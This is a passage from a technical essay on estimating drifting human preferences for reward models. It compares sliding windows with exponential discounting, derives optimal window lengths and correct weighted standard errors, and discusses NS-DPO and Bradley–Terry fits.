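Discounting and the matched window still respond differently to other kinds of change. After a jump, the discounted estimate moves faster at first but never fully catches up. When the window has dropped all the old data, after w periods, discounting still gives that data a total weight of γ^w, which is close to e⁻², or 13.5%, for any reasonably long window. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) finds that the effective window of an exponential smoother is twice its time constant, the time in which a weight falls to 1/e of its value, which explains the exponent of 2. If support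 for the second answer jumps from 27% to 73%, the fit with γ = 0.95 is still six percentage points short after 39 weeks, a gap of about eight times its standard error.

Under random-walk drift, discounting has a smaller mean squared lag than the window (about qw/4 against qw/3) and no more noise, so its mean squared error is smaller at every matched setting. The total squared lag after a single jump has the same ratio, so discounting also does better there if every week after the jump counts equally.

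The exponential average does worse than the windowed average when only the later weeks count. *Anytime Tail Averaging* (Le Roux, 2019) compared the two on the successive solutions of a regression algorithm, which move quickly at first and then settle. They performed about equally with windows of 10 steps, but the exponential average was clearly worse at 100 steps because it still contained some of the very poor early solutions. A preference that changes sharply once and then stays put would cause the same problem.

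### The standard error of a weighted fit

Many programs calculate a standard error from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharp peak means that the estimate of θ is precise, and in an unweighted fit its variance is 1 divided by the curvature. People often make the mistake of applying the same rule to a weighted fit.

The curvature of the weighted log-likelihood is p(1 − p)·Σk. With constant volume, Σk approaches n/(1 − γ). *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) gives this limit for one observation per period. Inverting the curvature yields σ²(1 − γ)/n, which is 1 + γ times the true variance. At γ = 0.95, this gives an effective sample of 2,000 comparisons instead of 3,900, and a standard error of 0.045 instead of 0.032. The variance is overestimated because a comparison with weight ½ contributes ½ to the curvature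 but only ¼ to the variance of the weighted sum.

The factor 1 + γ applies when the newest comparison has weight 1. Rescaling all the weights leaves the estimate unchanged but changes the curvature, so the standard error computed from the curvature can also be too small. In the running example, it is too small, at 0.020, if the weights average 1. If they add up to 1, the convention in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, it is 2.0.

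Langenbruch (2019), in *Parameter uncertainties in weighted unbinned maximum likelihood fits*, derives the correct formula for particle physicists, who face the same problem. At the fitted value, the weighted residuals k·(y − p̂) add up to zero. Expanding that condition around the true θ shows that the estimation error is roughly the weighted sum of residuals at the true value, divided by the curvature. The variance of the estimate is therefore the variance of that sum divided by the curvature squared:

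Var(θ̂) ≈ Σᵢ k(aᵢ)² (yᵢ − p̂)² / [p̂(1 − p̂) · Σᵢ k(aᵢ)]².

The numerator contains the squared weights and the denominator contains the square of their sum, so multiplying every weight by the same constant has no effect. For a single pair with constant p, the formula reduces to σ²/N_eff. In a model with many parameters, the curvature becomes a matrix H, the numerator becomes a matrix J, and the variance is H⁻¹JH⁻¹. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because J is between two copies of H⁻¹. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that it reduces to H⁻¹ when the model is correct and the fit is unweighted.

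For a single pair, a quicker fix is to multiply every weight by Σk/Σk², which is 1 + γ under discounting, before inverting the curvature. Langenbruch warns that this rescaling doesn't generally give the right answer in larger models. Refitting the model to many random resamples of the data does give the right answer, but it typically takes about a thousand fits. LMSYS tried both resampling and the sandwich formula for Chatbot Arena and chose the sandwich formula because its intervals were narrower in large samples.

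This version of the formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If one rater supplies ten comparisons and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large as the formula suggests. Adding up the weighted residuals within each rater before squaring corrects for this. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, uses clustered standard errors like these because many of its verdicts concern the same pair of conversations.

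### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

Even a correct standard error contains no information about lag. For the pool, it depends only on the number of comparisons and the overall share of wins. In the running example that share is 38%, and the standard error would be the same if 38% of raters had chosen the second style every week. (The drift does alter the true scatter of the pooled estimate slightly, to 0.0194 from the 0.0202 that the formula gives.)

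The table shows the average result of each fit in week 104, when the true gap is +0.50.

| Estimate | Effective number | Estimated gap | Standard error | Lag bias | Bias in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 104 only | 100 | +0.50 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Window, w = 26 | 2,600 | +0.25 | 0.040 | 0.25 | 6.3 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | 3,863 | +0.13 | 0.032 | 0.37 | 11.5 |
| Pool | 10,400 | −0.49 | 0.020 | 0.99 | 49 |

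The pool's 95% interval runs from −0.53 to −0.45, so every gap in it has the wrong sign. The window's interval, +0.17 to +0.33, also misses the true gap. Both intervals are accurate for the weighted average of past preferences, which is what they describe. Nagler and colleagues also define their target as the smoothed mean rather than the current one. Their method widens the intervals when there is a trend, but not by enough to cover the lag. In a simple case they work out, a steady trend at γ = 0.95 adds a standard deviation of about three periods' drift, while the lag is 19 periods' drift.

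More data makes the bias larger relative to the standard error. Collecting 400 comparisons a week instead of 100 would halve the pool's standard error and leave its lag bias unchanged, so the bias would equal 98 standard errors instead of 49. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same square-root growth for election polls with a fixed bias. Lengthening the record would increase the ratio even more, because after four years of the same drift the pooled estimate would be off by 2.2 with a standard error of 0.014.

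Large surveys have failed in this way. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that the intervals from a survey run through Facebook were so narrow, and centred so far from the truth, that they had essentially no chance of containing it. The survey's bias came from who answered rather than when, but the effect on the intervals is the same.

Zhang and Li (2026) offer a closer parallel in *Stable but Wrong*. They simulate a measuring instrument that slowly drifts while the quantity it measures stays fixed. The estimate converges to the true value plus the average drift, and its reported uncertainty shrinks as its error grows. They conclude that the problem can't be detected from the data and that a sliding window doesn't solve it. Neither conclusion applies to changing preferences. The drifting instrument's latest readings are its worst, whereas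 the latest comparisons are the best evidence of what people want now. The change can also be detected by comparing data from different dates. In the running example, separate fits to the first and second years differ by 1.02, or 24 standard errors. That test can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in prompts or raters, but it shows that the pooled interval is unsafe to use for the present.

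Reports of reward estimates could at least state what their intervals leave out. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) states that its intervals treat the recorded comparisons as independent and exclude any change of judge. An analyst willing to assume a maximum rate of change can also widen the interval by the corresponding bound on the lag. For the 26-week window, the estimated share is 56%, the usual margin is 1.9 percentage points and the bound is 6.3 points. The wider interval runs from 48% to 64% and contains the true 62%. It also contains 50%, so the analyst could not yet say which style raters now prefer.

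## The best window for a given drift rate and data volume

In the running example, the 26-week window lags too far behind and a fit to week 104 alone is too noisy, so a window of intermediate length should do better than either. The usual measure for choosing that length is the mean squared error, which counts both kinds of error because it equals the squared lag bias plus the variance.

### Steady drift and the cube-root law

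A window of w periods has a lag bias of δ(w − 1)/2 and a variance of σ²/(nw). Writing w for w − 1, which makes little difference unless the window is very short, gives

mean squared error ≈ δ²w²/4 + σ²/(nw).

Lengthening the window increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, so δ²w/2 = σ²/(nw²), and the best length is

w* = (2σ²/(nδ²))^(1/3).

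At this length the variance is twice the squared bias, because making the window 1% longer raises the squared bias by about 2% and lowers the variance by about 1%, and at the optimum the increase must equal the decrease. The root mean squared error is then (√3/2)·δw*.

In the running example σ² is close to 4, so σ²/n is 0.04 and w* is the cube root of 200, or 5.8 weeks. Keeping w − 1 in the formula gives 6.2 weeks. The best whole number of weeks is 6 either way. A 6-week window leaves out 94% of the record and has a lag of 0.05, a standard error of 0.08 and a root mean squared error of 0.10. The root mean squared error is 0.21 for the last week alone, 0.25 for the 26-week window and 0.99 for the pool.

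For exponential discounting, the mean squared error is

δ²γ²/(1 − γ)² + (σ²/n)·(1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

If 1 − γ is small, this is close to δ²/(1 − γ)² + σ²(1 − γ)/(2n), which is smallest at

1 − γ = (4nδ²/σ²)^(1/3).

Singh derives the same cube root for regressions on streaming data. The exact condition for the best γ appears in an appendix to *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026), a paper about an algorithm for training neural networks. In the notation used here, it is δ²γ(1 + γ)² = (σ²/n)(1 − γ)³, which always has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. In the running example the solution is γ = 0.72, which matches a 6.2-week window. The cube-root approximation gives 0.66 because 1 − γ is not small here, but using it would raise the root mean squared error by only 3%.

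For steady drift, the non-negative weights that minimize mean squared error fall linearly to zero, here over about eight and a half weeks. They lower root mean squared error by about 4% compared with the best window, so they are rarely worth the trouble.

### What follows from the cube root

Eight times as much data halves the length of the best window. In the running example, raising the volume to 800 comparisons a week would shorten the best window from six weeks to about three, but increase the number of comparisons in it from 600 to about 2,400. The extra data reduces the noise, so the analyst can use a shorter window with less lag. As volume grows, a window fixed in weeks therefore becomes too long, and one fixed in number of comparisons becomes too short.

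Drift also means that extra data reduces error less. Under steady drift, eight times as much data divides the root mean squared error by 2, compared with 2.8 for a constant preference.

Pooling is best when the record is shorter than w*, since every comparison then falls inside the best window. Setting T = w* in the formula shows that this holds while the preference has moved by less than √2, or about 1.4, standard errors of the pooled estimate since the record began. With two years of data at 100 comparisons a week, that standard error is 0.02, so the limit is 0.028 in log-odds, or 0.7 percentage points near an even split. Few preferences are likely to be that stable over two years. Pooling is much easier to defend for small records. With only 100 comparisons in total, the standard error is 0.2, and the preference can move by 0.28, or about seven points, before a shorter window would do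 better.

The same calculation shows that drift within the best window is too small to detect. The preference moves by about 1.4 standard errors of the window's estimate from the first week to the last. If an analyst fitted each half of the window separately, the expected difference between the two fits would be only about a third of its standard error. Estimating δ therefore requires data from a longer period than estimating the current preference.

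The window doesn't have to be exactly right. If its length is c times the best one, the mean squared error is (c² + 2/c)/3 times the minimum. Doubling the best length raises the root mean squared error by 29%, and halving it raises the error by 19%. Overestimating the drift rate by a factor of two when choosing the window raises the error by 9%, and underestimating it by the same factor raises the error by 12%. A window four times too long more than doubles the error, while one four times too short raises it by 64%, so it is better to err on the short side.

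Economists have found the same law in a different form. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, prove that the best window for a forecast grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of observations in the record. In their model a coefficient follows a fixed smooth curve from the start of the record to the end, so a longer record means less change per observation. The drift rate is therefore proportional to 1/T, and substituting this into the cube-root law gives T^(2/3). The result holds only if the coefficient is still changing. It also leaves the constant of proportionality unknown, so a forecaster can't use it to set a window directly.

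### Random-walk drift and the square-root law

Under random-walk drift the mean squared lag of a window is close to qw/3. It grows in proportion to w instead of w². The mean squared error is

qw/3 + σ²/(nw),

which is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

w* = (3σ²/(nq))^(1/2).

For discounting with 1 − γ small, the corresponding sum is q/(2(1 − γ)) + σ²(1 − γ)/(2n), and the best setting is

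1 − γ = (nq/σ²)^(1/2).

Here, quadrupling the data halves the best window and doubles the number of comparisons in it. The error falls even more slowly than under steady drift, and halving the root mean squared error takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

Singh credits the square-root law to a classic signal-processing study, Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976), *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*. An LMS filter adjusts its coefficients slightly after each new sample, and the size of the adjustment corresponds to 1 − γ. Widrow and his colleagues let the ideal coefficients drift at random and found that the error from noise was proportional to the speed of adaptation, while the error from lag was inversely proportional to it. The best speed is therefore the one that makes the two errors equal. Both errors were also proportional to the number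 of coefficients, so that number doesn't affect the best speed.

For discounting, the law follows from an older and more exact result. Muth's 1960 proof that exponential weights are optimal for a random walk came with a formula for the best factor. According to Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, even this was a special case of results in Wold's doctoral thesis of 1938. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, write the formula in a convenient way. In the notation used here, it is

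√(nq)/σ = (1 − γ)/√γ.

The left side is the typical step divided by the noise in one period's data. When γ is close to 1, the √γ has little effect and the equation reduces approximately to the square-root law. Pesaran and his co-authors warn that exponential weights can be a poor approximation to the best weights if the record is short and γ is close to 1.

The usual discount factors imply very little change. Forecasters commonly use values between 0.95 and 0.99, and 0.95 is right when the typical step is only about 5% of the noise. With 100 comparisons a week, the noise in a week's estimate is 0.2, so γ = 0.95 suits a random walk with weekly steps of 0.01. If the drift is steady, the same factor suits a rate of only 0.0012 a week, about one-seventeenth of the rate in the running example.

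Exponential weights are optimal here. The best window has a mean squared error about 15% larger than that of the best exponential discounting, and a window would need a third more data to reach the same error.

A delay before anyone uses the estimate shortens the best window under steady drift, but not under random-walk drift. Under steady drift, the delay adds to the lag, so extra lag from a long window increases the mean squared error by more. With a delay of half a year, the best window in the running example shrinks from six weeks to two. This only reduces the root mean squared error from 0.58 to 0.55, because most of the error now comes from the delay itself. Under random-walk drift, a delay of h periods adds qh to the mean squared error whatever the window, so the best length stays the same. This agrees with Muth's finding that the best forecast for the next period is also the best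 for every later one.

### The kind of drift matters as well as its size

The table applies both laws to records with 100 comparisons a week whose outcomes split almost evenly. The errors are root mean squared errors in log-odds, and the pool covers 104 weeks.

| Drift | Best window | Comparisons in it | Best γ | Error of best window | Error of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 0.02 a week | 6 weeks | 600 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
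| Steady, 0.002 a week | 27 weeks | 2,700 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Random walk, weekly steps of 0.02 | 17 weeks | 1,700 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

With steps of the same size, 0.02 a week, the best window is almost three times as long for a random walk (17 weeks) as for steady drift (6 weeks). If it isn't clear which kind of drift is present, the shorter window is again safer. Using 17 weeks when the drift is steady gives an error of 0.17, 75% above the minimum, while using 6 weeks when the preference is a random walk gives 0.085, 28% above the minimum.

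The distance the preference moves over the whole record is no better a guide to the best window. In the table's last two rows, the preference moves by about 0.2 in two years, but the best window is 27 weeks for the steady drift and 17 weeks for the random walk. The random walk covers most of its distance in short swings, so after 16 weeks it has typically moved by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the steady drift. Recent movement makes data out of date, so the random walk needs a shorter window.

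Real preferences may follow a steady trend and take random steps at the same time. Singh shows that for a steady trend with independent random steps on top, the squared lags from the two sources add. The total squared error for a window is then δ²w²/4 + qw/3 + σ²/(nw). Combining the table's last two rows (a trend of 0.002 a week and random steps of 0.02) gives a best window of about 16 weeks, close to the 17 for the random walk alone. The trend contributes more to the lag than the random steps only in windows longer than 4q/(3δ²), which is 133 weeks here, so a weak trend hardly matters in short windows.

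### Whether to keep old data after a jump

Suppose the preference jumped by D at a known date and was otherwise constant. The record holds M comparisons from before the jump and m from after it. The analyst can pool all the comparisons or drop the old ones.

Dropping it leaves no bias and a variance of σ²/m. Pooling gives the old data a share M/(m + M) of the weight, so the bias is DM/(m + M) and the variance is σ²/(m + M). Pooling therefore has the smaller mean squared error when

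D²M²/(m + M)² < σ²/m − σ²/(m + M).

The right side equals σ²M/(m(m + M)). Multiplying both sides by (m + M)²/M² leaves

D² < σ²(1/m + 1/M).

The right side is the variance of the difference between two separate fits, one to the old data and one to the new, so the old data is worth keeping if the jump is smaller than one standard error of that difference.

With 10,000 old comparisons and 100 new ones a week, pooling is better after one week for jumps below 0.20, or about five percentage points near an even split. This limit falls to 0.10 after four weeks and 0.045 after 25 weeks. A jump of 0.5, from 50% to 62%, exceeds the limit after about 16 new comparisons, roughly a day's supply, though the formulas are only rough for such small numbers. When the change in preferences is large and obvious, an analyst should drop the old data almost at once.

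*A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error loss* (Boot and Pick, 2017) gives the same limit of one standard error for regression forecasts. Boot and Pick add that the limit can rise to three standard errors if the date of the jump is unknown, because a misplaced date either lets old data into the new fit or leaves new data out. In the example with four weeks of new data, a jump of up to 0.3 could then be worth ignoring.

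The analyst usually doesn't know D either and has to estimate it from the data. An ordinary significance test checks for a jump of any size, and at the 5% level it detects one when the estimated jump exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Boot and Pick instead test whether the jump is large enough to make pooling worse, which raises the threshold to about 2.65 standard errors. In a large collection of macroeconomic and financial series, a standard test found two to three times as many breaks as their test, which counts only breaks that matter for forecasting. Acting only on those breaks made forecasts substantially more accurate on average. A statistically significant change in preferences is therefore not always a good enough reason to discard older data.

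### Keeping part of the old data

Near the limit, both options are wasteful. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that the best window often reaches back past the jump, and that it should reach further when the jump is small, when recent data is scarce, or when the data has become noisier since the jump. For a single pair, if D² is above half the limit, the best window contains

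m / (1 − σ²/(2mD²))

comparisons in total. With 400 new comparisons and a jump of 0.2, that is 457, so the window should include 57 old ones. The mean squared error is 6% lower than with the new data alone. At a jump of 0.1, where pooling and dropping are almost equally good, the best window has about as many old comparisons as new ones and reduces the mean squared error by a quarter.

A window has to choose which old comparisons to include, although they are all equally out of date. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich instead derive the best weight for every observation. The result is a step function, with one weight for all the new data and a smaller one for all the old data. In the notation used here, each old comparison should count for

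1 / (1 + MD²/σ²)

of a new one. Together, the M old comparisons are then worth fewer than σ²/D² new ones, however large M is. That is at most 100 new comparisons for a jump of 0.2, and at most 16 for a jump of 0.5.

With 10,000 old comparisons, 400 new ones and a jump of 0.1, the old data together should count as much as 385 new comparisons. The mean squared error is then 0.0051, compared with 0.0100 for dropping the old data and 0.0096 for pooling. Down-weighting therefore nearly halves the error in a case where pooling and dropping perform almost equally well. But it requires an estimate of the jump size D, and Pesaran and colleagues find that estimates of the dates and sizes of breaks are often so imprecise that relying on them makes forecasts worse.

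After several jumps, the latest data may not deserve the most weight. Suppose the gap was −0.2 for 1,000 comparisons, then +0.2 for 4,000, and has been 0 for the latest 100. The two older stretches are biased in opposite directions, so the right mixture of them has almost no bias and much less noise than the latest 100 comparisons alone. The best weights count each of the earliest comparisons about 1.6 times as much as each of the latest. Pesaran and colleagues call this result striking, but it is hard to exploit because it requires knowing the size of both jumps.

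### When only a speed limit is known

The laws above assume a particular pattern of drift. If the analyst assumes only a cap on the rate of change, as Jagerman and colleagues do, the best window is the one with the smallest error bound.

In the running example, the share of raters who prefer the second style changes by at most half a percentage point a week. However the preference moves within that limit, a six-week window has a bias of at most 1.25 points. Its standard error is at most 2.04 points, since sampling variance is greatest when raters are evenly split. The root mean squared error is therefore at most 2.4 points. The window is the same length as before because steady drift at the maximum rate is the worst case.

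Learning theorists usually state this result for one observation per period and leave out the constants. In *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Han, Huang and Wang (2024) consider an average whose true value moves by at most Δ per period. A window of k periods has an error of at most about kΔ from drift and 1/√k from noise. Balancing the two gives a window of order Δ^(−2/3) and an error of order Δ^(1/3). If we measure time in the running example in comparisons instead of weeks, the drift of half a percentage point per 100 comparisons makes Δ equal to 0.00005. Δ^(−2/3) is then 737 comparisons, not far from the 600 in the six-week window.

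The same balance holds for more complicated estimates. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe it for families of classifiers. The VC dimension, ν, measures how flexible a family is. More flexible families fit more of the noise, so the noise term becomes √(ν/k). The best window grows to order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error to order (νΔ)^(1/3). At the same drift rate, a family with eight times the VC dimension needs a window twice as long and has twice the error.

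Barve and Long (1997), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that no method can improve on this rate. They measured drift by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, which for a single pair is the change in the share. They showed that for a learner to stay within ε of the best classifier in the family, the drift per observation can be at most of order ε³/ν. Solving for ε gives an error of at least order (νΔ)^(1/3). They also gave an algorithm that comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, and Mazzetto and Upfal credit Philip Long with removing the factor in 1998.

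The limit applies to every way of weighting the data, including discounting, but only if the preference may follow any path within the maximum drift rate. If the preference instead follows a random walk with small steps, the best achievable error is proportional to the square root of the step size, which is well below the cube root.

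## Weighted fitting of a full reward model

A full reward model uses one set of parameters to score answers to every kind of prompt. The age weights enter the fit as before, but drift can now change some parameters without changing others, and recent comparisons may carry information about only some parameters, so a single mean age no longer describes the fitted model.

### The error to first order

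Suppose each answer has d features, such as its length or friendliness, and the model's score is the sum of the features multiplied by d parameters, θ. In a language model, the features can be the activations of the last layer. For comparison i, let zᵢ be the features of the second answer minus those of the first, so that the reward gap is zᵢ·θ. The weighted likelihood peaks where

Σᵢ k(aᵢ)(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ) zᵢ = 0,

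with p̂ᵢ the fitted probability. For a single pair, this is the earlier result that the fitted probability equals the weighted share of wins.

Each choice yᵢ is the true probability on the day plus noise εᵢ. If θᵢ denotes the true parameters on that day and preferences have not moved too far, the true probability exceeds the fitted one by about vᵢ zᵢ·(θᵢ − θ̂), where vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the slope of the logistic curve. Substituting this and solving for the error at the target time T gives

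θ̂ − θ_T ≈ H⁻¹ Σᵢ k(aᵢ)vᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ(θᵢ − θ_T) + H⁻¹ Σᵢ k(aᵢ)εᵢzᵢ,

with H = Σᵢ k(aᵢ)vᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ.

The first term is the lag, an average of the past displacements θᵢ − θ_T that weights each comparison by its age weight times its information, vᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ. A comparison carries no information about a feature on which its two answers agree, and little about any feature if nearly all raters would choose the same answer. The second term is the noise, and its variance is the sandwich formula H⁻¹JH⁻¹.

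The same expansion holds near the solution for a neural network whose features change in training, if zᵢ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the parameters. Networks usually have more parameters than the data can determine, so H has no inverse unless something else, such as a penalty on large parameters, constrains the remaining directions.

### Each direction has its own mean age

Under steady drift, δ becomes a list of d rates and a comparison of age a has a displacement of −aδ. The lag is then −Aδ, where the matrix

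A = H⁻¹ Σᵢ aᵢk(aᵢ)vᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ

takes the place of the mean age. A direction u in parameter space is a particular combination of parameters, and its mean age is

A(u) = Σᵢ aᵢk(aᵢ)vᵢ(zᵢ·u)² / Σᵢ k(aᵢ)vᵢ(zᵢ·u)².

Only comparisons whose answers differ along u contribute. If every period has the same mix of comparisons, the data have the same mean age in every direction. Otherwise, the data are oldest in the directions that raters have rarely compared recently.

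Suppose raters used to compare the two styles from the running example 50 times a week on coding questions and 50 times a week on poems. Twenty weeks ago the developer shifted the work toward coding, and raters have since made 98 comparisons a week on coding questions and 2 on poems. The model has a separate gap for each topic. Both gaps drift by 0.02 a week, and raters still choose each style about half the time.

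| Fit | Topic | Mean age in weeks | Lag bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, w = 26 | Coding | 11.2 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Window, w = 26 | Poems | 21.0 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Window, w = 6 | Coding | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Window, w = 6 | Poems | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | Coding | 14.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.95 | Poems | 35.8 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

The 26-week window has a mean age of 12.5 weeks overall, but its data on poems is 21 weeks old on average because 300 of the 340 comparisons come from its first six weeks. Discounting does worse on poems because it also includes data from before the window, when 50 comparisons arrived each week. The six-week window has little lag in either topic but holds only 12 comparisons of poems. The best window is six weeks for coding and 20 for poems, so no single length suits both. A developer could instead forget old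 data only in the directions where new data has arrived.

Uneven ages can also create false differences between topics. Many models would have one parameter for the general appeal of the second style and another for its extra appeal in poems. Raters in this example always liked the style equally in both topics, so the second parameter should be zero. With the 26-week window, the fitted gap for poems lags more than the gap for coding, so the model estimates the extra appeal at about −0.2.

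### Errors larger than the drift

With a single gap, the lag can't exceed the largest past displacement, because the average lies within the range of the values averaged. But a matrix-weighted average can fall outside that range.

Suppose that in older comparisons the second answer was friendlier by one unit and 10 words longer, and in recent ones it was friendlier by one unit and equally long. Raters never cared about length, but their reward for friendliness rose from 0 to 0.2 between the two periods. The reward gap between the two answers was 0 in the old data and 0.2 in the new. Because the model doesn't include dates, the fit explains this difference by the extra 10 words, with a reward of −0.02 per word. If length is measured in hundreds of words, the length parameter is wrong by 2, ten times the change in the reward for friendliness. With enough data, any positive weights on the two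 periods give the same estimates.

Cheung and colleagues wrongly claimed in 2019 that the lag of a sliding-window regression is at most the total drift within the window. They were studying the linear bandit, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and observes a reward that depends linearly on the option's features. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives counterexamples and notes that three later papers had repeated the faulty argument. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) lists its own early version among those three. The 2020 and 2021 papers both prove a weaker bound, which multiplies the drift by a factor of order √(dw/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters.

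The correction changes the recommended window length. Under the cube-root law, the best window is proportional to δ^(−2/3). The extra factor raises the lag from order δw to order δw^(3/2), which makes the best window proportional to δ^(−1/2). This square root comes from a cautious bound on the effect of uneven data and is unrelated to the square-root law for random-walk drift. It is not yet known whether windows and discounting perform this much worse in the worst case or whether the bound is loose.

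### NS-DPO

Son and colleagues apply exponential discounting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. DPO relies on an implied reward. Up to a constant that cancels in comparisons, an answer's reward is τ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under a fixed reference model. The number τ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Let hᵢ be the implied reward of the answer that the rater preferred minus that of the other answer. Son and colleagues call their version NS-DPO, for non-stationary DPO, and minimise

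−Σᵢ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · log(1 / (1 + e^(−hᵢ))),

where tᵢ is the date of comparison i and T is the present. With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. The latest comparisons date from T − 1 and have weight 1, so the target lies one period after the newest data. Under steady drift, the lag for a single gap is therefore δ/(1 − γ) instead of δγ/(1 − γ).

Their theory covers models with fixed features and splits the error into a learning term and a tracking term. These correspond to the noise and the lag in the expansion above, except that the tracking term keeps the exact difference in probabilities and the learning term includes the pull of a penalty on large parameters. Apart from that pull, the learning term is at most of order √(d/n), where n in their notation is the total number of comparisons. The tracking term is at most of order

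B√d / (T√n · (1 − γ)^(3/2)),

where B is a cap on the total distance that the parameters travel over the record. A further factor, √(T(1 − γ)), accounts for the data that discounting effectively discards. Setting

γ = 1 − (B/(dT))^(1/2)

gives a loss in expected reward of order d·√B·n^(−1/4). Without drift, the usual rate is n^(−1/2).

The proof assumes that B is known and that the number of comparisons in each period stays between two fixed limits. It also assumes that the reference model's answers vary in every feature direction, and that the mix of prompts and answers doesn't depend on the date. Under the last assumption, the comparisons have the same mean age in every direction, apart from chance, so the theory doesn't cover the example with poems and coding questions.

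Even with these assumptions, the guarantee can't hold for every pattern of drift that a cap on the total allows. If the whole change happens in the last step before T, every comparison in the record reflects the old preference. More data can't reveal the new one, yet the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. One step of the proof wrongly bounds the tracking error as if the drift were spread evenly over the record. The bound has the right order for evenly spread drift, because it corresponds to a lag of about δ/(1 − γ). Bandit research can use a cap on total drift because it sums the losses over all dates, and a late jump affects only a few dates.

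The value of γ that the formula gives also depends on how the analyst divides up time. In the running example B is 2.06 and d is 1. With weekly periods T is 104 and γ is 0.86. With daily periods T is 728 and γ is 0.947 a day, which compounds to 0.68 a week. If every comparison counts as its own period, the weekly figure falls to 0.24. The formula leaves out the number of comparisons per period, which the theory treats as a constant. The best value for the running example was 0.72, and using 0.86 instead raises the root mean squared error from about 0.10 to 0.13. The formula is more useful for showing how memory should change with drift and model size than for choosing a value of γ.

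### A simpler analysis of discounted fits

*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) simplifies the theory of discounted estimates for bandits. It uses the same split into lag and noise, but earlier proofs measured the two parts on different scales. Those proofs required a second matrix with squared weights for the noise, the counterpart of J in the sandwich formula, and a new probability inequality for each type of model.

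Wang and colleagues treat an observation of weight k as an ordinary observation whose features and noise have both been multiplied by √k. Since k is at most 1, this never increases the noise, so the standard inequality for unweighted data applies. A single matrix, H, can then be used for both parts of the error. With constant volume, however, using H alone overstates the variance by a factor of 1 + γ, as it does for a single pair, so the interval can be up to about 1.4 times as wide as it needs to be.

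Their bound on the lag multiplies each past movement of the parameters by the square root of the total weight on data from before that movement, so an old movement adds little to the bound. The tracking bound for NS-DPO depends only on the total movement. Like the other general bounds, their lag bound is far from tight in simple cases. With γ = 0.95, features of length at most 1 and the penalty that Wang and colleagues recommend, it allows a lag of 177 periods' drift under steady drift, while the exact lag for a single gap is 20 periods' drift.

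For linear rewards, they recommend the same γ as Son and colleagues, with one observation per period. For logistic choices, they multiply B by the largest and smallest slopes the logistic curve can take. In the running example these are 0.25 and 0.14, which gives a γ of 0.77 a week. This is close to the best value of 0.72, but partly by luck, since the theory ignores constant factors. The approach also improves the guarantee for drifting logistic models, so that the total loss over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), as in the linear case, instead of T^(4/5).

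### When a short window has no fit

A short window may contain too little data for any fit. With two comparisons of poems a week, the two verdicts in a one-week window would be identical about half the time. The likelihood would then keep rising as the gap grew, so the estimate would be infinite.

A 1957 paper by Lester Ford gives the exact condition for fitting unique, finite scores to N options with one score each. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. If the two groups never met, their scores can shift freely against each other. If they met and one group won every time, the fitted difference between them is infinite. Bong and colleagues bound the probability that the condition fails by 4N·exp(−NMp/2), where M is the minimum number of comparisons per pair and p is the smallest chance that any option has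 of beating another. With ten options and p = 0.1, halving a window that holds 20 comparisons per pair raises the bound from 0.2% to 27%.

Sports data often fails the condition. In one round of the US National Football League, 32 teams play 16 games, which leaves 16 pairs unconnected to each other. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that even a week of professional basketball games didn't connect all the teams.

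Bong and colleagues fix this by smoothing the win counts over time before fitting. Their weights never reach zero, so if the full record satisfies the condition, the smoothed counts satisfy it at every date. Exponential discounting has the same advantage over a window. In simulations with 50 options and one comparison per pair at each of 50 dates, the smoothed estimates placed options an average of 2.3 places from their true rank, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

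The repair makes a fit possible by relying on old data. For scores of this kind, H has the structure of a weighted network, and for any assignment of numbers uᵢ to the options,

uᵀHu = Σ hᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)²,

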